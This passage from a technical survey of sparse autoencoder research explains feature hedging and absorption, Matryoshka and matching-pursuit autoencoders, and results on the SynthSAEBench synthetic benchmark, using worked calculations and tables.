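The method did worse when the parent was important. Feature 6 already had the highest product of rate and squared strength, and the team made it the parent of features 5 and 7. An ordinary tied SAE represented these three features with two mixed latents and used the freed latent for feature 3. With the extra loss, the SAE recovered features 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8 cleanly but lost feature 6. The team suspected that the penalty made it hard for the latent on feature 3 to move to feature 6.

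A researcher could easily miss this failure because every latent matches a planted feature, so the MCC would be a perfect 1. Yet the missing feature is the most general of the three, and its absence adds the most error.

The same thing happened when the team represented the 20 features in 19 dimensions, where each pair had a cosine similarity of about ±0.05. The ordinary tied SAE mixed features 5, 6 and 7. With the extra loss, the SAE again learned clean latents for every feature it kept but left out feature 6.

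The method relies on each feature firing at a fixed strength. If a feature's strength varied a lot, many of its genuine activations would fall below 70% of the maximum, and the loss would penalise them too. In the discussion under the post, one of the team noted that features arranged in a circle would also produce multiple peaks, even without a hierarchy, because different points on the circle overlap in direction. The team struggled to make the method work on SAEs for real language models, where they suspected that the peaks overlap.

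### One latent, worked by hand

The SAEs with five latents still had to represent both parents and children. An SAE too narrow to represent any children might learn the parent cleanly. To test this, the team trained SAEs with a single latent on four features, all of strength 1. The parent fired in 30% of samples, and each of its two children fired in 40% of the samples that contained the parent. The fourth feature fired independently in 20% of samples.

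The latent represented a mix of the parent feature and both child features, but not the independent feature. The tied and untied SAEs learned nearly the same direction, and the untied SAE's encoder almost matched its decoder.

An illustrative calculation shows why. It ignores the SAE's offsets and the independent feature, and considers only samples in which the parent fires. Let the latent have direction u, of length 1, and let it reconstruct each sample x as well as a single direction can. The squared error is then

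‖x‖² − (u·x)²

so the best u is the one with the largest average (u·x)². The children are interchangeable, so u has a component s along the parent and the same component t along each child, with s² + 2t² = 1. The children appear independently of each other, each with probability 0.4, so the average is

s² + 1.6st + 1.12t²

This is largest at s ≈ 0.83 and t ≈ 0.40, so the latent has a cosine of about 0.83 with the parent and 0.40 with each child. The table compares its errors with those of a latent that points exactly at the parent.

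| Features present | Share of the parent's samples | Error, parent's direction | Error, mixed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent only | 0.36 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Parent and one child | 0.48 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Parent and both children | 0.16 | 2 | 0.36 |
| Average | | 0.80 | 0.41 |

The correct latent reconstructs 36% of these samples perfectly and the rest poorly. The mixed latent never reconstructs a sample perfectly, but its average error is about half as large. The calculation has no sparsity penalty, so reconstruction error alone is enough to produce the mixture.

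The team cautioned that the problem would be less severe if the parent fired mostly without any given child, as it might in language models. In this toy model, each child was present in 40% of the parent's appearances, a high proportion.

### Feature hedging

In 2025 Chanin and colleagues named this failure feature hedging and analyzed it more fully. It happens when an SAE is too narrow to give each of two correlated features its own latent, whether or not the features form a hierarchy. The SAE then has a latent for one feature and mixes in some of the other, because this reduces the reconstruction error.

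Their toy model was even smaller, with two orthogonal features in 50 dimensions and one latent. Both features had strength 1, and the first appeared in 25% of samples. They changed only how often the second feature appeared with and without the first:

| Relation | Second feature's rate when the first is present | Second feature's rate when the first is absent | Second feature's part in the latent |
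|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | none |
| Hierarchical | 0.2 | 0 | positive |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | positive at a low L1 penalty |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | negative |

In the independent case the second feature didn't vanish entirely. The decoder's offset contained it at a strength of 0.2, exactly its firing rate.

This offset suggests a simple explanation for all four rows. Suppose the latent fires at 1 only when the first feature is present. The SAE can't detect the second feature directly, so its best reconstruction includes that feature's average strength, which can depend on whether the latent fires. The offset supplies the average for when the latent is silent, and the latent, when it fires, adds the difference between the firing average and the silent one. That difference is 0 for independent features, +0.2 for the hierarchy, +0.1 for the positive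 correlation and −0.1 for the negative one, which gives the right sign in every row.

For the hierarchy, Chanin and colleagues measured the size of the mixture as well. The child's part was about a quarter of the parent's, in the encoder and the decoder alike. This is slightly more than 0.2, because a latent with the child in its encoder also fires harder when the child is present. To allow for this, let the latent's direction be proportional to p + mq, where p is the parent's direction and q is the child's. If the child is present in a share r of the parent's appearances, the average squared error on those samples is

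(1 + r) − (1 + 2rm + rm²)/(1 + m²)

With r = 0.2, the error is lowest at m ≈ 0.24, close to the measured quarter. The formula also shows why some mixing always lowers the error in a strict hierarchy. A small m reduces the error by about 2rm and increases it by an amount proportional to m². However rare the child is, the reduction is larger when m is small enough, but the best m is small for a rare child, about 0.05 when r = 0.05.

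Chanin and colleagues computed the loss of a tied SAE with one latent as they moved that latent step by step from the parent's direction to the child's. When the parent appeared alone in 30% of samples and with the child in 10%, the loss was lowest between the parent's direction and an equal mixture of the two directions. The same was true when they swapped the percentages. An L1 penalty of 0.1 did not change the result in either case.

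A stronger L1 penalty reduces mixing only when the two features are positively correlated and the second sometimes appears without the first. In that case, the mixed encoder makes the latent fire on samples that contain only the second feature, and these extra firings increase the L1 loss. Mixing disappeared at a penalty of 0.1 but not at 0.001. In a strict hierarchy, the child never appears without its parent, so mixing causes no extra firings. With a negative correlation, the encoder contains a negative component of the second feature, which can't make the latent fire more often.

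Adding a second latent worked better. The two-latent SAE recovered both positively correlated features with the low penalty, and two latents were also enough for the negative correlation. Since the data had not changed, this is good evidence that the shortage of latents caused the one-latent SAE's worse results.

The experiment with two features and one latent is very small, but Dorrell reaches a similar conclusion without assuming how the data are generated. He asks when an optimal dictionary can leave a feature in its reconstruction error. If "labrador" appears only with "dog", a dictionary with a latent for "dog" and none for "labrador" has to move some of the labrador direction into the dog latent, even if the two directions are orthogonal. A feature that varies widely while the latent is off can stay out of that latent. His analysis covers the same L1 objective but replaces the encoder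 with an ideal one.

### Telling hedging from absorption

Hedging and absorption can both distort the latent for a parent feature. The same parent and child features can produce either problem, depending on whether the child has its own latent.

| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Does the child have its own latent? | no | yes |
| Cause | reconstruction error | pressure for sparsity |
| Child's direction in the parent latent's encoder | positive | negative |
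| Child's direction in the parent latent's decoder | positive | none |
| Relation between features | any correlation | hierarchy |
| Effect of a wider SAE | less hedging | more absorption |

The encoder rows matter most in practice, because a hedging latent fires more strongly on a dog than on other animals, while an absorbed latent doesn't fire on a dog. Hedging changes the encoder and decoder in the same way, so tying them doesn't prevent it. This explains why the tied SAE could recover all the features when it had enough latents but failed with five latents for 20 features.

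Widening an SAE reduces hedging but allows absorption. With a second latent, the one-latent SAE no longer has to represent the parent and child with the same latent. The parent latent's decoder no longer includes the child's direction, but its encoder can now subtract that direction, which is absorption. Making the SAE narrower to avoid absorption brings the hedging back. Matryoshka SAEs face the same trade-off because their inner prefixes are narrow SAEs.

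Hedging, as originally defined, affects a latent's encoder and decoder in the same way, so we would expect a high cosine between them. Zhang and colleagues instead describe hedging as a mismatch between the two, and argue that it can't explain their results on a small language model because the median cosine was 0.94. That value can't rule out hedging in the original sense.

### Too few active latents

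An SAE with enough latents can still hedge if it can activate too few of them at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) planted five orthogonal features in 20 dimensions, each present in 40% of samples, so the average sample contained two. Feature 0 had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 recovered all five features.

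They then lowered the L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct dictionary, so that any change could only come from the loss. The latents for features 1 to 4 each took on some of feature 0. When the correlation was −0.4, they took on a negative amount of feature 0, and when the correlation was zero, they took on none. The BatchTopK SAE in the absorption experiments also had an L0 limit that was slightly too low.

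A larger version had 50 features, 11 of them active in an average sample. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE with an L0 of 5 and compared it with the correct dictionary under the same limit. The trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary. Researchers often compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given L0, which here would lead them to reject the correct dictionary.

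They also proved that the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum for a tied SAE with no offsets if some samples contain more features than the limit allows. The argument resembles the one for a single latent. When a feature is present but its own latent can't fire, another active latent can reduce the error by including a little of that feature. If the amount is small enough, the benefit outweighs the harm.

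The proof doesn't quite match the experiments. It predicts positive mixing whenever two features compete in this way, even if they are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. The difference is probably due to the decoder offset in the trained SAEs. As in the model with one latent, the offset can supply a feature's average strength, so that the latents capture only the correlation.

An SAE that is too narrow still mixes features when its L0 is set correctly. For an SAE with 25 latents and 50 features to learn, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated the right L0 as 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common. Latents were cleanest near that value, but they still contained parts of the features that had no latent.

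Correcting the L0 late in training didn't fully work either. In the model with 50 features and 50 latents, an SAE that started with an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 learned the right features. One that started at 2 and went up to 11 ended training with many wrong latents, even after 5,000 steps at the correct L0.

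## Trees of planted features and autoencoders trained on nested prefixes

A narrow SAE mixes child features into the parent's latent, while in a wide SAE the children's latents absorb the parent. In *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Nabeshima (2024) proposed training a single SAE to be narrow and wide at once. The latents are ordered, and the first few must reconstruct the input by themselves, as must a series of longer runs, up to the full set. Each run starts at the first latent and is called a prefix. The shorter prefixes are nested inside the longer ones like Russian dolls, hence the name "Matryoshka."

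### The nested loss

If a prefix contains the first m latents, its reconstruction is

â_m = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

and training minimises the sum of the losses of several prefixes:

L = Σ (‖a − â_m‖² + λS_m), summed over the chosen values of m

Here S_m is the sparsity penalty on the first m latents. If the only prefix is the full set, this is the loss of an ordinary SAE.

All the prefixes share one encoder, so a latent has the same activation on a given sample in every prefix that contains it. It therefore can't be inactive in the full SAE, where a later latent would make up for its absence, and still be active in a short prefix that lacks the later latent.

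For example, in the first absorption experiment, the parent appeared in 25% of samples and the child in 5%, always with the parent, and both had strength 1. Suppose an SAE has two latents and two prefixes, one with only the first latent and one with both. The first latent tracks the parent because the parent is far more common than the child. The second latent then learns the child, but it could also come to carry the parent's direction, which would let the first latent stay off when the child is present. The table compares the average losses with and without this hole in the first latent's activity, ignoring shrinkage.

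| | Separate latents | First latent has a hole |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, first latent alone | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Squared error, both latents | 0 | 0 |
| L1, first latent alone | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| L1, both latents | 0.30 | 0.271 |

With both latents, the hole adds no reconstruction error and lowers the L1 penalty, so an ordinary SAE learns it. With the first latent alone, nothing reconstructs the parent on the child's samples, so the squared error on those samples rises from 1 to 2. The hole adds 0.05 to the total error and lowers the L1 penalty by about 0.079λ, so it reduces the loss only if λ is above roughly 0.63. Chanin and colleagues saw absorption at λ = 0.00003, where the reduction in the L1 penalty is about two millionths.

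Nabeshima used ten prefixes for each training batch. One was always the full SAE, because the last latents would otherwise get too little training. Nabeshima sampled the lengths of the other nine from a Pareto distribution, which favours short prefixes. The prefixes share most of their computation, so training took only 1.5 times as long as for an ordinary SAE. After every batch, Nabeshima also moved the latents that contributed most to the reconstruction to the front, but later found that the toy model worked about as often without this step.

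### Two planted trees

Nabeshima tested the method on a tree of features. Each branch had a probability that the child appeared when its parent was present. The root was always present and didn't count as a feature. The features had random orthogonal directions in 30 dimensions and strengths close to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The SAEs had one latent per feature, and Nabeshima trained them for 20,000 steps with a logarithmic sparsity penalty instead of L1.

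In the ordinary SAE, the parents' latents did not fire when their children fired. On most runs of the Matryoshka SAE, each latent fired whenever its feature was present. On the other runs, usually one latent, and sometimes a few, got stuck in a bad state. The claim in the post's abstract that Matryoshka SAEs "completely avoid issues" in the toy model is too strong, given these stuck latents and the mixing described below.

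Nabeshima then worked with Bart Bussmann, who had been working on the same idea. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), they and their colleagues planted 20 features in 20 dimensions. Eleven were at the top level, and three of those had three children each. Children of the same parent never appeared together, and an average sample contained 1.23 features. Both SAEs had 20 latents and trained for 40,000 steps on batches of 200 samples. The Matryoshka SAE again used ten random prefixes, this time with an L1 penalty on each.

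The ordinary SAE showed absorption in its activations and in its decoder, where the latents for child features pointed partly along their parent features' directions. Each of the Matryoshka SAE's latents lined up with one planted feature and had only small similarities to the other features.

This is a clear improvement, but on an easy problem, because the features fit into the space without superposition and the SAE had the right number of latents. Bussmann and colleagues also adjusted the sparsity penalty during training so that the Matryoshka SAE would reach the true L0 of 1.2338, although nobody knows the true L0 for a language model.

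### Why the parents' latents still lean towards their children

The small similarities that remained in Nabeshima's tree had a pattern. The parents' latents pointed slightly towards their children, and the children's latents pointed slightly away from their siblings and very slightly away from their parents. The parents' latents also fired a little more strongly when a child was present.

A reader of the post asked whether the random choice of prefixes caused the mixing, since a child's latent might sometimes escape the pressure. Nabeshima then trained the SAE with every possible prefix in every batch. The same mixing appeared in the better of two runs, and in the other the SAE failed to represent one of the features.

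Nabeshima's explanation was that some prefix always contains the parent's latent without the child's. That prefix has too few latents for both features, so the parent's latent hedges by mixing in part of the child feature, and adding more prefixes doesn't prevent this. In a longer prefix that contains the child's latent, that latent has to cancel what the parent's latent wrongly added, including part of every sibling feature.

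The reader confirmed the first part with a smaller test. The test used one parent feature, present in 30% of samples, and two child features that never appeared together, each present in 40% of the samples containing the parent. All three features were orthogonal and had strength 1. The Matryoshka SAE had three latents, with prefixes of one and three latents. The parent's latent contained some of both children, and each child's latent contained a negative amount of the other child. An ordinary SAE with a single latent learned the same mixture for the parent.

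The size of these effects can be worked out if the one-latent prefix alone decides what the first latent learns. Let p be the parent's direction and q₁ and q₂ the children's. The single direction that best reconstructs the samples is then about

0.86p + 0.36q₁ + 0.36q₂

This latent fires at 0.86 when the parent is alone and at 1.22 when a child is present, which matches the stronger firing that Nabeshima saw. On a sample with the first child, the true activation vector is p + q₁. After the parent's latent has made its contribution, the part left for the child's latent is

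−0.05p + 0.55q₁ − 0.45q₂

The large negative term cancels the sibling that the parent's latent wrongly added. The small negative term cancels an excess of the parent, because a latent that fires at 1.22 adds 1.05 of p when the sample contains only 1. This calculation seems to account for the slight negative similarity between children and parents that Nabeshima had listed as unexplained.

In actual training the mixing should be weaker, because the full SAE's loss penalizes it. When the parent appears alone, the mixed latent leaves a squared error of about 0.27, and neither of the children's latents can correct it. The children were also unusually common in this test.

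The two disagreed about whether the mixing is a fault. Nabeshima noted that the samples with the parent form three clusters, at p, p + q₁ and p + q₂, all in similar directions. A latent that means "one of these three clusters is active" would naturally point somewhere between them, so including a bit of the children "doesn't seem that inappropriate". The reader replied that an SAE ought to learn the true features at least where the experimenter knows them, since there is little reason to trust a method's results on a language model if it can't handle simple cases without superposition.

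### A child that comes first in the order

Nested training prevents holes only if the parent's latent comes before the child's. The same reader gave an example in which the child's might come first. Suppose the parent appears in 30% of samples with strength 2, and the child appears in 15% with strength 10. Leaving out a feature increases the reconstruction error by its rate times its squared strength, which is 0.3 × 2² = 1.2 for the parent and 0.15 × 10² = 15 for the child. The SAE would probably learn the child first and merge the parent into it.

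A calculation like the one above supports this. The best single direction for these samples has a cosine of 0.98 with the child and 0.20 with the parent, which is almost exactly the direction of a sample that contains both. A later latent can then represent the parent on the samples where it appears alone. This is ordinary absorption, and training on nested prefixes does not discourage it, because the latent that carries both features is already in the shortest prefix.

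Nobody in the discussion tested this case, and the reader thought that such strong child features might never occur in a language model. Even with less extreme numbers, though, the nested loss puts first whichever feature reduces the error most, which need not be the most general one.

Nabeshima raised a related worry that absorption might survive when parent and child latents are next to each other in the order, particularly if the child is about as common as the parent without the child. Only a prefix that ends exactly between the two can separate them, and random sampling seldom picks that length.

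### Giving the short prefixes less weight

In their paper on hedging, Chanin and colleagues tried to set the two failures against each other. Hedging and absorption change the encoder of the parent's latent in opposite directions. If a short prefix causes hedging and the full SAE causes absorption, some mixture of their losses should make the two cancel. They therefore multiplied each prefix's loss by a weight β_m:

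L = Σ β_m(‖a − â_m‖² + λS_m)

Their toy model had a parent feature, present in 25% of samples, and three child features, each present in 15% of the samples containing the parent. The four features were orthogonal in 50 dimensions. The SAE had four latents and one prefix, which contained only the parent's latent. The prefix had weight β, and the full SAE had weight 1.

With β = 0, the short prefix had no influence, and the SAE showed ordinary absorption. At the other extreme, when the short prefix alone determined the parent's latent, that latent's encoder took on positive amounts of all three children. At β = 0.25, the two effects nearly cancelled, and the SAE represented the four features almost perfectly. A standard Matryoshka SAE has β = 1, so it gives the short prefix too much weight in this toy model.

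The cancellation applies only to the encoder, because absorption doesn't affect the decoder direction of the parent's latent. A smaller β presumably improves the decoder by reducing the influence of the short prefix.

Chanin and colleagues started every run from the correct dictionary so that the latents would stay in the same order. The experiment therefore shows which weight keeps the SAE near that dictionary, but not whether training from a random start would reach it.

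Chanin and colleagues then gave the children unequal firing rates, so that they fired in 2%, 20% and 50% of the cases where the parent did. The best single weight β was now about 0.17, but it left some of both problems. The parent's latent still hedged slightly towards the most common child, and the rarest child still absorbed a little of the parent. This fits the earlier result that hedging grows with the child's firing rate. Chanin and colleagues suggested learning a separate weight for each latent. They had found both values of β by comparing the latents with the planted features, which nobody can do for a language model.

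Fixing the parent's latent in place may also make the autoencoder more likely to lose the children's latents. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, one shared parent direction replaces the latents of k active children once the penalty per latent, λ, exceeds α²k/(k − 1), where α is the length of each child's unique part. If a short prefix already ties the first latent to the parent, representing a child's unique part adds λ to the penalty and reduces the error by α². The threshold therefore falls to α², half the ordinary value when two children are active. This argument is only a heuristic, although Zhang and colleagues saw the predicted shift in their simulations.

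### Choosing latents one at a time

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) changed the encoder instead of the loss. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, they built an SAE around matching pursuit, an older signal-processing algorithm. An ordinary encoder computes all its activations in one step. Matching pursuit selects the latent whose direction best matches the input, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the process on what is left.

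Suppose a sample contains a parent with strength 1.6 and a child with strength 1.3, in orthogonal directions p and q. The encoder first selects the parent's latent and subtracts 1.6p. Only 1.3q remains, so it selects the child's latent and stops.

They used the same tree shape as Bussmann and colleagues but set their own feature frequencies. Every sample contained exactly one of the 11 top-level features. The three with children each appeared in 20% of samples, and the other eight each appeared in 5%. Each child appeared in 20% of the samples that contained its parent, never with a sibling, so samples contained 1.36 features on average. Feature strengths varied around 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25.

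They also varied the similarity between siblings, the features on the same level of a branch. They started with 20 orthogonal directions, then mixed each direction with those of its siblings until siblings had a chosen cosine similarity, while parents stayed orthogonal to their children. This is meant to imitate language models, where related concepts such as "dog" and "cat" may have similar directions.

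| Similarity between siblings | Ordinary SAEs (ReLU and BatchTopK) | Matryoshka SAE | Matching pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | absorption | absorption avoided in some runs, negative similarity between siblings | exact recovery |
| 0.3 | absorption, some sibling similarity recovered | inconsistent | exact recovery |
| 0.6 | some sibling similarity recovered | sibling similarity lost | partial recovery |
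| 0.9 | poor, some sibling similarity among children | poor | hierarchy kept, sibling similarity lost |

With orthogonal siblings, the ordinary SAEs still detected which features were present but underestimated the parent when a child was active. This is the partial absorption that Chanin and colleagues had seen when the parent's strength varied. The Matryoshka SAE did worse than in the original tests, failing in two of the four runs that Costa and colleagues show in detail for orthogonal siblings. They trained it for 15,000 steps instead of the original 40,000, which may be part of the reason. The negative similarities between siblings match the prediction from the calculation for one parent and two children.

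Costa and colleagues attribute the success of matching pursuit to its encoder, but their matching-pursuit SAE also differed from the others in other ways. It had tied weights, and tying alone had let an ordinary SAE recover a parent and child when it had enough latents. It also had no sparsity target. It kept selecting latents until the remainder was shorter than 0.05 or the set of active latents stopped changing, so nothing rewarded it for explaining two features with one latent. Training an ordinary tied SAE on the same tree would have helped separate these causes.

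The varying strengths may also have helped. An absorbed latent with direction (p + q)/√2 would remove 1.45 of each feature from the sample above and leave 0.15p − 0.15q, which is large enough to require further steps, while the correct latents would leave nothing. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes this kind of hierarchy and may work less well on data without one. A later benchmark tests matching pursuit with thousands of planted features.

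A more direct approach is to build parent and child links into the SAE itself, as Cao (2026) does in *Tree SAE*. Cao argues that it isn't enough to require that a child fire only when its parent does. In a language model, pairs of latents with unrelated meanings can also follow this rule. For instance, a latent that fires on most tokens could look like the parent of almost any other latent. Cao therefore adds a condition on how the two latents reconstruct the input together. Planted trees hide the need for this condition because the experimenter ensures that only real parent and child pairs follow the rule.

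### Nested pairs in a crowded space

The trees above had no more features than dimensions, but Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, planted 256 features in random directions in 64 dimensions. The features were grouped into 128 possible parent-child pairs, and the share of pairs that were hierarchical varied across runs from none to all. A parent appeared in one in 32 samples and a hierarchical child in one in 1,024. Plascencia trained 200 ordinary L1 SAEs with 256 or 512 latents.

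None of the SAEs recovered all the features, and none had a latent that clearly merged two features. They reconstructed the samples almost perfectly, but most of their latents did not resemble any planted feature. Depending on the setting, the typical feature had a cosine similarity of 0.47 to 0.73 with its best-matching latent, and the share of latents that were active was 10 to 28 times the true share of active features. Doubling the training time made almost no difference. Another 3,300 runs with a more common training method also produced no full recovery and no merged latents.

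The SAEs failed just as badly when none of the pairs were hierarchical, so hierarchy can't be the main cause. Crowding is a more likely cause. Without hierarchy, each sample contained about eight features, and there were four times as many features as dimensions. The Conjecture team had recovered nearly all its planted directions with about five active features and only twice as many features as dimensions. Too weak a penalty could also explain such dense activations, but the latents matched the features best at a penalty of 0.003 and less well at 0.01, so a stronger penalty alone doesn't look like an easy fix.

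Plascencia didn't train a Matryoshka or matching-pursuit SAE on this data, so it is unknown whether either would do better. The result does weaken the inference from the small trees that calculating which dictionary has the lowest loss roughly predicts what an SAE will learn. With two hierarchical features, theory predicts that the best L1 solution merges them, and small SAEs learn something close to it. With hundreds of features in superposition, training may never get near the best solution.

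## A benchmark with 16,384 planted features

Most of the toy models with parent and child features had 20 planted features or fewer, and the largest had 256. SynthSAEBench tests whether the findings from small models hold at a much larger scale. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put hierarchy, correlation and superposition into one set of 16,384 features and trained five kinds of SAE on it under matched conditions. Anyone can download the same synthetic model, so different groups can compare their scores directly.

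### How the generator makes a sample

Each planted feature has a direction, a firing rate and a typical strength. To make a sample, the generator first decides which features fire. It draws one number per feature from a normal distribution in which the numbers are correlated with one another, and feature i fires if its number gᵢ is above a threshold:

gᵢ > Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the feature's firing rate and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For example, a feature that should fire in 2.5% of samples has a threshold of about 1.96. The threshold sets how often each feature fires, and the correlations influence which features fire together.

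A full table of correlations between 16,384 features would have about 268 million entries. The generator instead gives each feature 25 random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.1. The correlation between two features' values of g is found by multiplying their numbers pair by pair and adding the products. These correlations average zero and are typically about 0.05 in size, which is weak compared with the 0.4 the same researchers had planted in their five-feature model.

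The generator then draws a strength for every feature that fires. The average strength falls from 5.0 for the most frequent feature to 4.0 for the rarest, and each feature has its own spread around its average, usually about 0.5.

Next comes the hierarchy. The generator works down each tree from the root and applies three rules at every level:

1. If a parent is off, its children are set to zero.
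2. If several children of one parent are still on, one of them, chosen at random, stays on and the others are set to zero.
3. The strength of the remaining child is multiplied by the parent's strength and divided by the parent's average strength.

Finally, the generator multiplies each direction by its feature's strength, adds the results together and adds a constant offset.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso illustrate the hierarchy with a tree in which "animal" has the children "dog" and "bird". Below "dog" are "poodle" and "husky", and below "bird" are "eagle" and "hawk". The table follows one invented sample through this tree, with an average strength of 5 for every feature.

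| Feature | Strength drawn | Final strength | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 6.0 | 6.0 | root, so no rule applies |
| Dog | 5.0 | 6.0 | chosen over "bird", then multiplied by 6/5 |
| Bird | 4.8 | 0 | lost to "dog" |
| Husky | 4.5 | 5.4 | multiplied by 6/5, because "dog" is now at 6.0 |
| Eagle | 5.1 | 0 | parent is off |
| Poodle, hawk | none | 0 | did not fire |

If "animal" had not fired, the whole tree would have been silent.

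The third rule should make full absorption easier than it was in an earlier experiment by Chanin and colleagues. In that experiment, the parent's strength varied independently of the child's, so the child's latent couldn't match it and absorption was only partial. In SynthSAEBench, the child's strength rises and falls with the parent's. The ratio between the two changes only with the child's own draw, so a latent that adds both directions in a fixed ratio makes smaller errors.

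### Keeping a child's firing rate on target

The first two rules only turn features off, so without a correction every child would fire too rarely. Suppose "animal" should fire in 20% of samples and "dog" in 4%. If the generator drew "dog" at 4%, only a fifth of those firings would coincide with "animal", and the final rate would be 0.8%. The generator therefore divides the child's target rate by the parent's and draws "dog" at 0.04/0.20 = 20%.

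The same division works further down the tree. If "husky" should fire in 0.5% of samples and "dog" fires in 4%, the generator draws "husky" at 0.005/0.04 = 12.5% when "dog" is active. This step doesn't need the rate of "animal", because the final rate of "dog" already reflects it.

Exclusive siblings need a second correction, which multiplies the rate by

1 + (sum of the siblings' targets)/(parent's target)

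In the benchmark, every parent has four children. If each child of "animal" has a target of 4%, the factor is 1 + 0.12/0.20 = 1.6, and the generator draws each child at 32% instead of 20%. After the random choice among siblings, each child fires in about 3.9% of samples. Without the second correction, it would fire in about 3.0%.

Both corrections are approximate because they assume that siblings fire independently. Neither correction works when the children's target rates add up to more than the parent's rate, because mutually exclusive children can't fire more often in total than their parent.

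### The standard configuration

The standard model arranges 10,880 of its 16,384 features in 128 trees. Each tree has a root, 4 children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren, for a total of 85 features. The other 5,504 features have no parent or children. All the features share 768 dimensions, as many as in the small language model Pythia-160m, and the activation vectors have roughly the same average length as those in one of Pythia's layers.

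The directions start out random, and a short optimisation then pushes them apart. Afterwards, a feature's absolute cosine similarity to its closest neighbour is about 0.15 on average. This crowding depends more on the number of dimensions than on the number of features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso placed 262,144 directions in 4,096 dimensions, the figure stayed below 0.08.

The target firing rates range from 40% to 0.05%, with a few common features and many rare ones. Samples contain 34 active features on average.

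The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents and trains on 200 million samples, which takes 15 to 20 minutes on one GPU. It is deliberately too narrow for the data, with one latent for every four planted features. An average sample has 34 active features, of which about 25 are among the 4,096 most frequent. Even if the SAE learned exactly those 4,096, about nine active features per sample would have no latent.

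*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) shows that those 4,096 features are all in the trees, because features outside the trees are too infrequent to be included. Features at higher levels of the trees are more frequent, so the 4,096 are all 128 roots, all 512 children, all 2,048 grandchildren and 1,408 of the 8,192 great-grandchildren. If SAEs mostly learn the most frequent features, as Chanin assumes, the benchmark's scores reflect almost only features in trees.

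### Better recovery with worse reconstruction

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained each kind of SAE at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds for each value. The table gives the average scores listed in the benchmark's documentation. Uniqueness is the number of different planted features that are the best match for at least one latent, divided by the number of latents.

| SAE | F1, L0 of 20 | F1, L0 of 25 | MCC, L0 of 25 | Uniqueness, L0 of 25 | Explained variance, L0 of 25 |
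|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.860 | 0.879 | 0.793 | 0.999 | 0.779 |
| BatchTopK | 0.818 | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.984 | 0.792 |
| JumpReLU | 0.824 | 0.732 | 0.753 | 0.989 | 0.795 |
| L1 | 0.578 | 0.556 | 0.604 | 0.898 | 0.765 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.444 | 0.446 | 0.693 | 0.828 | 0.835 |

At an L0 of 25, the Matryoshka SAE recovers the planted features best, with an F1 of about 0.88, but it reconstructs the samples worse than all the others except the L1 SAE. Matching pursuit has the best reconstruction and the lowest F1. The F1 scores varied by less than 0.005 between seeds, so chance doesn't explain the ranking.

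A rough calculation suggests that the Matryoshka SAE's reconstruction isn't really a weakness. Suppose an SAE had exactly the right latents for the 4,096 most frequent features and always fired them correctly. It would still miss about nine slightly weaker features in each sample, so its explained variance would be about 0.77. The Matryoshka SAE is close to that value. Matching pursuit is well above it, which an SAE can achieve only by using its latents to help reconstruct features they don't represent. In the model with 50 features, a trained SAE also reconstructed its inputs better than the correct dictionary did.

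Even an F1 of 0.88 leaves a lot of room for improvement. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained logistic regression probes, which are linear classifiers, to detect the 4,096 most frequent features. The probes reached an average F1 of 0.974. They had an advantage over the SAEs because they were trained on labels for the features present in each sample. But their score shows that a linear classifier can read nearly all of this information from the activation vectors, despite the superposition.

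The Matryoshka SAE may also have had an advantage. Its prefixes contained 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents. There are exactly 128 root features, the same as the size of the first prefix, and they are also the most frequent features. Nobody could match an SAE's prefixes to a language model's feature hierarchy in this way.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) got a different ranking on SynthSAEBench in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, where they trained four kinds of SAE with settings from an earlier experiment of theirs. With 20 active latents, the TopK SAE had a mean max cosine similarity of 0.64, JumpReLU 0.44, BatchTopK 0.32 and Matryoshka 0.31. Matryoshka also came last with 100 active latents. The TopK SAE explained 90% of the variance with 20 latents, far more than any SAE in the table above, so the two sets of runs are not directly comparable. They still show that the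 Matryoshka SAE's lead depends on how researchers train it.

### Precision, recall and the number of active latents

As L0 rises, every kind of SAE gains recall and loses precision. Part of this trade-off is unavoidable. Suppose each latent tracks a different one of the 4,096 most frequent features, about 25 of which are active in an average sample. If an SAE fires 45 latents, at least 20 of them fire wrongly, so at most 56% of its firings can be correct. If it fires only 15, it can detect at most 60% of the 25 features.

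F1 should therefore be highest at an L0 of about 25. The Matryoshka SAE's F1 peaks at about 25 to 30, according to Chanin, but the F1 of the other four SAEs mostly falls as L0 rises. BatchTopK's F1, for example, drops from 0.818 at an L0 of 20 to 0.732 at 25.

The documentation attributes the better results at 20 to absorption, which makes sense because an SAE that absorbs parent features needs fewer than 25 latents for a sample with 25 features. With a limit of 25, it uses the remaining activations on latents whose features are absent. On this account, the Matryoshka SAE does better at 25 because it absorbs less.

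This is the best evidence in these results that absorption persists at scale, but it is indirect because none of the benchmark's scores measures absorption. Absorption lowers recall, but so does interference that makes a latent miss weak firings. Separate scores for parent features and features without children would help distinguish the two causes.

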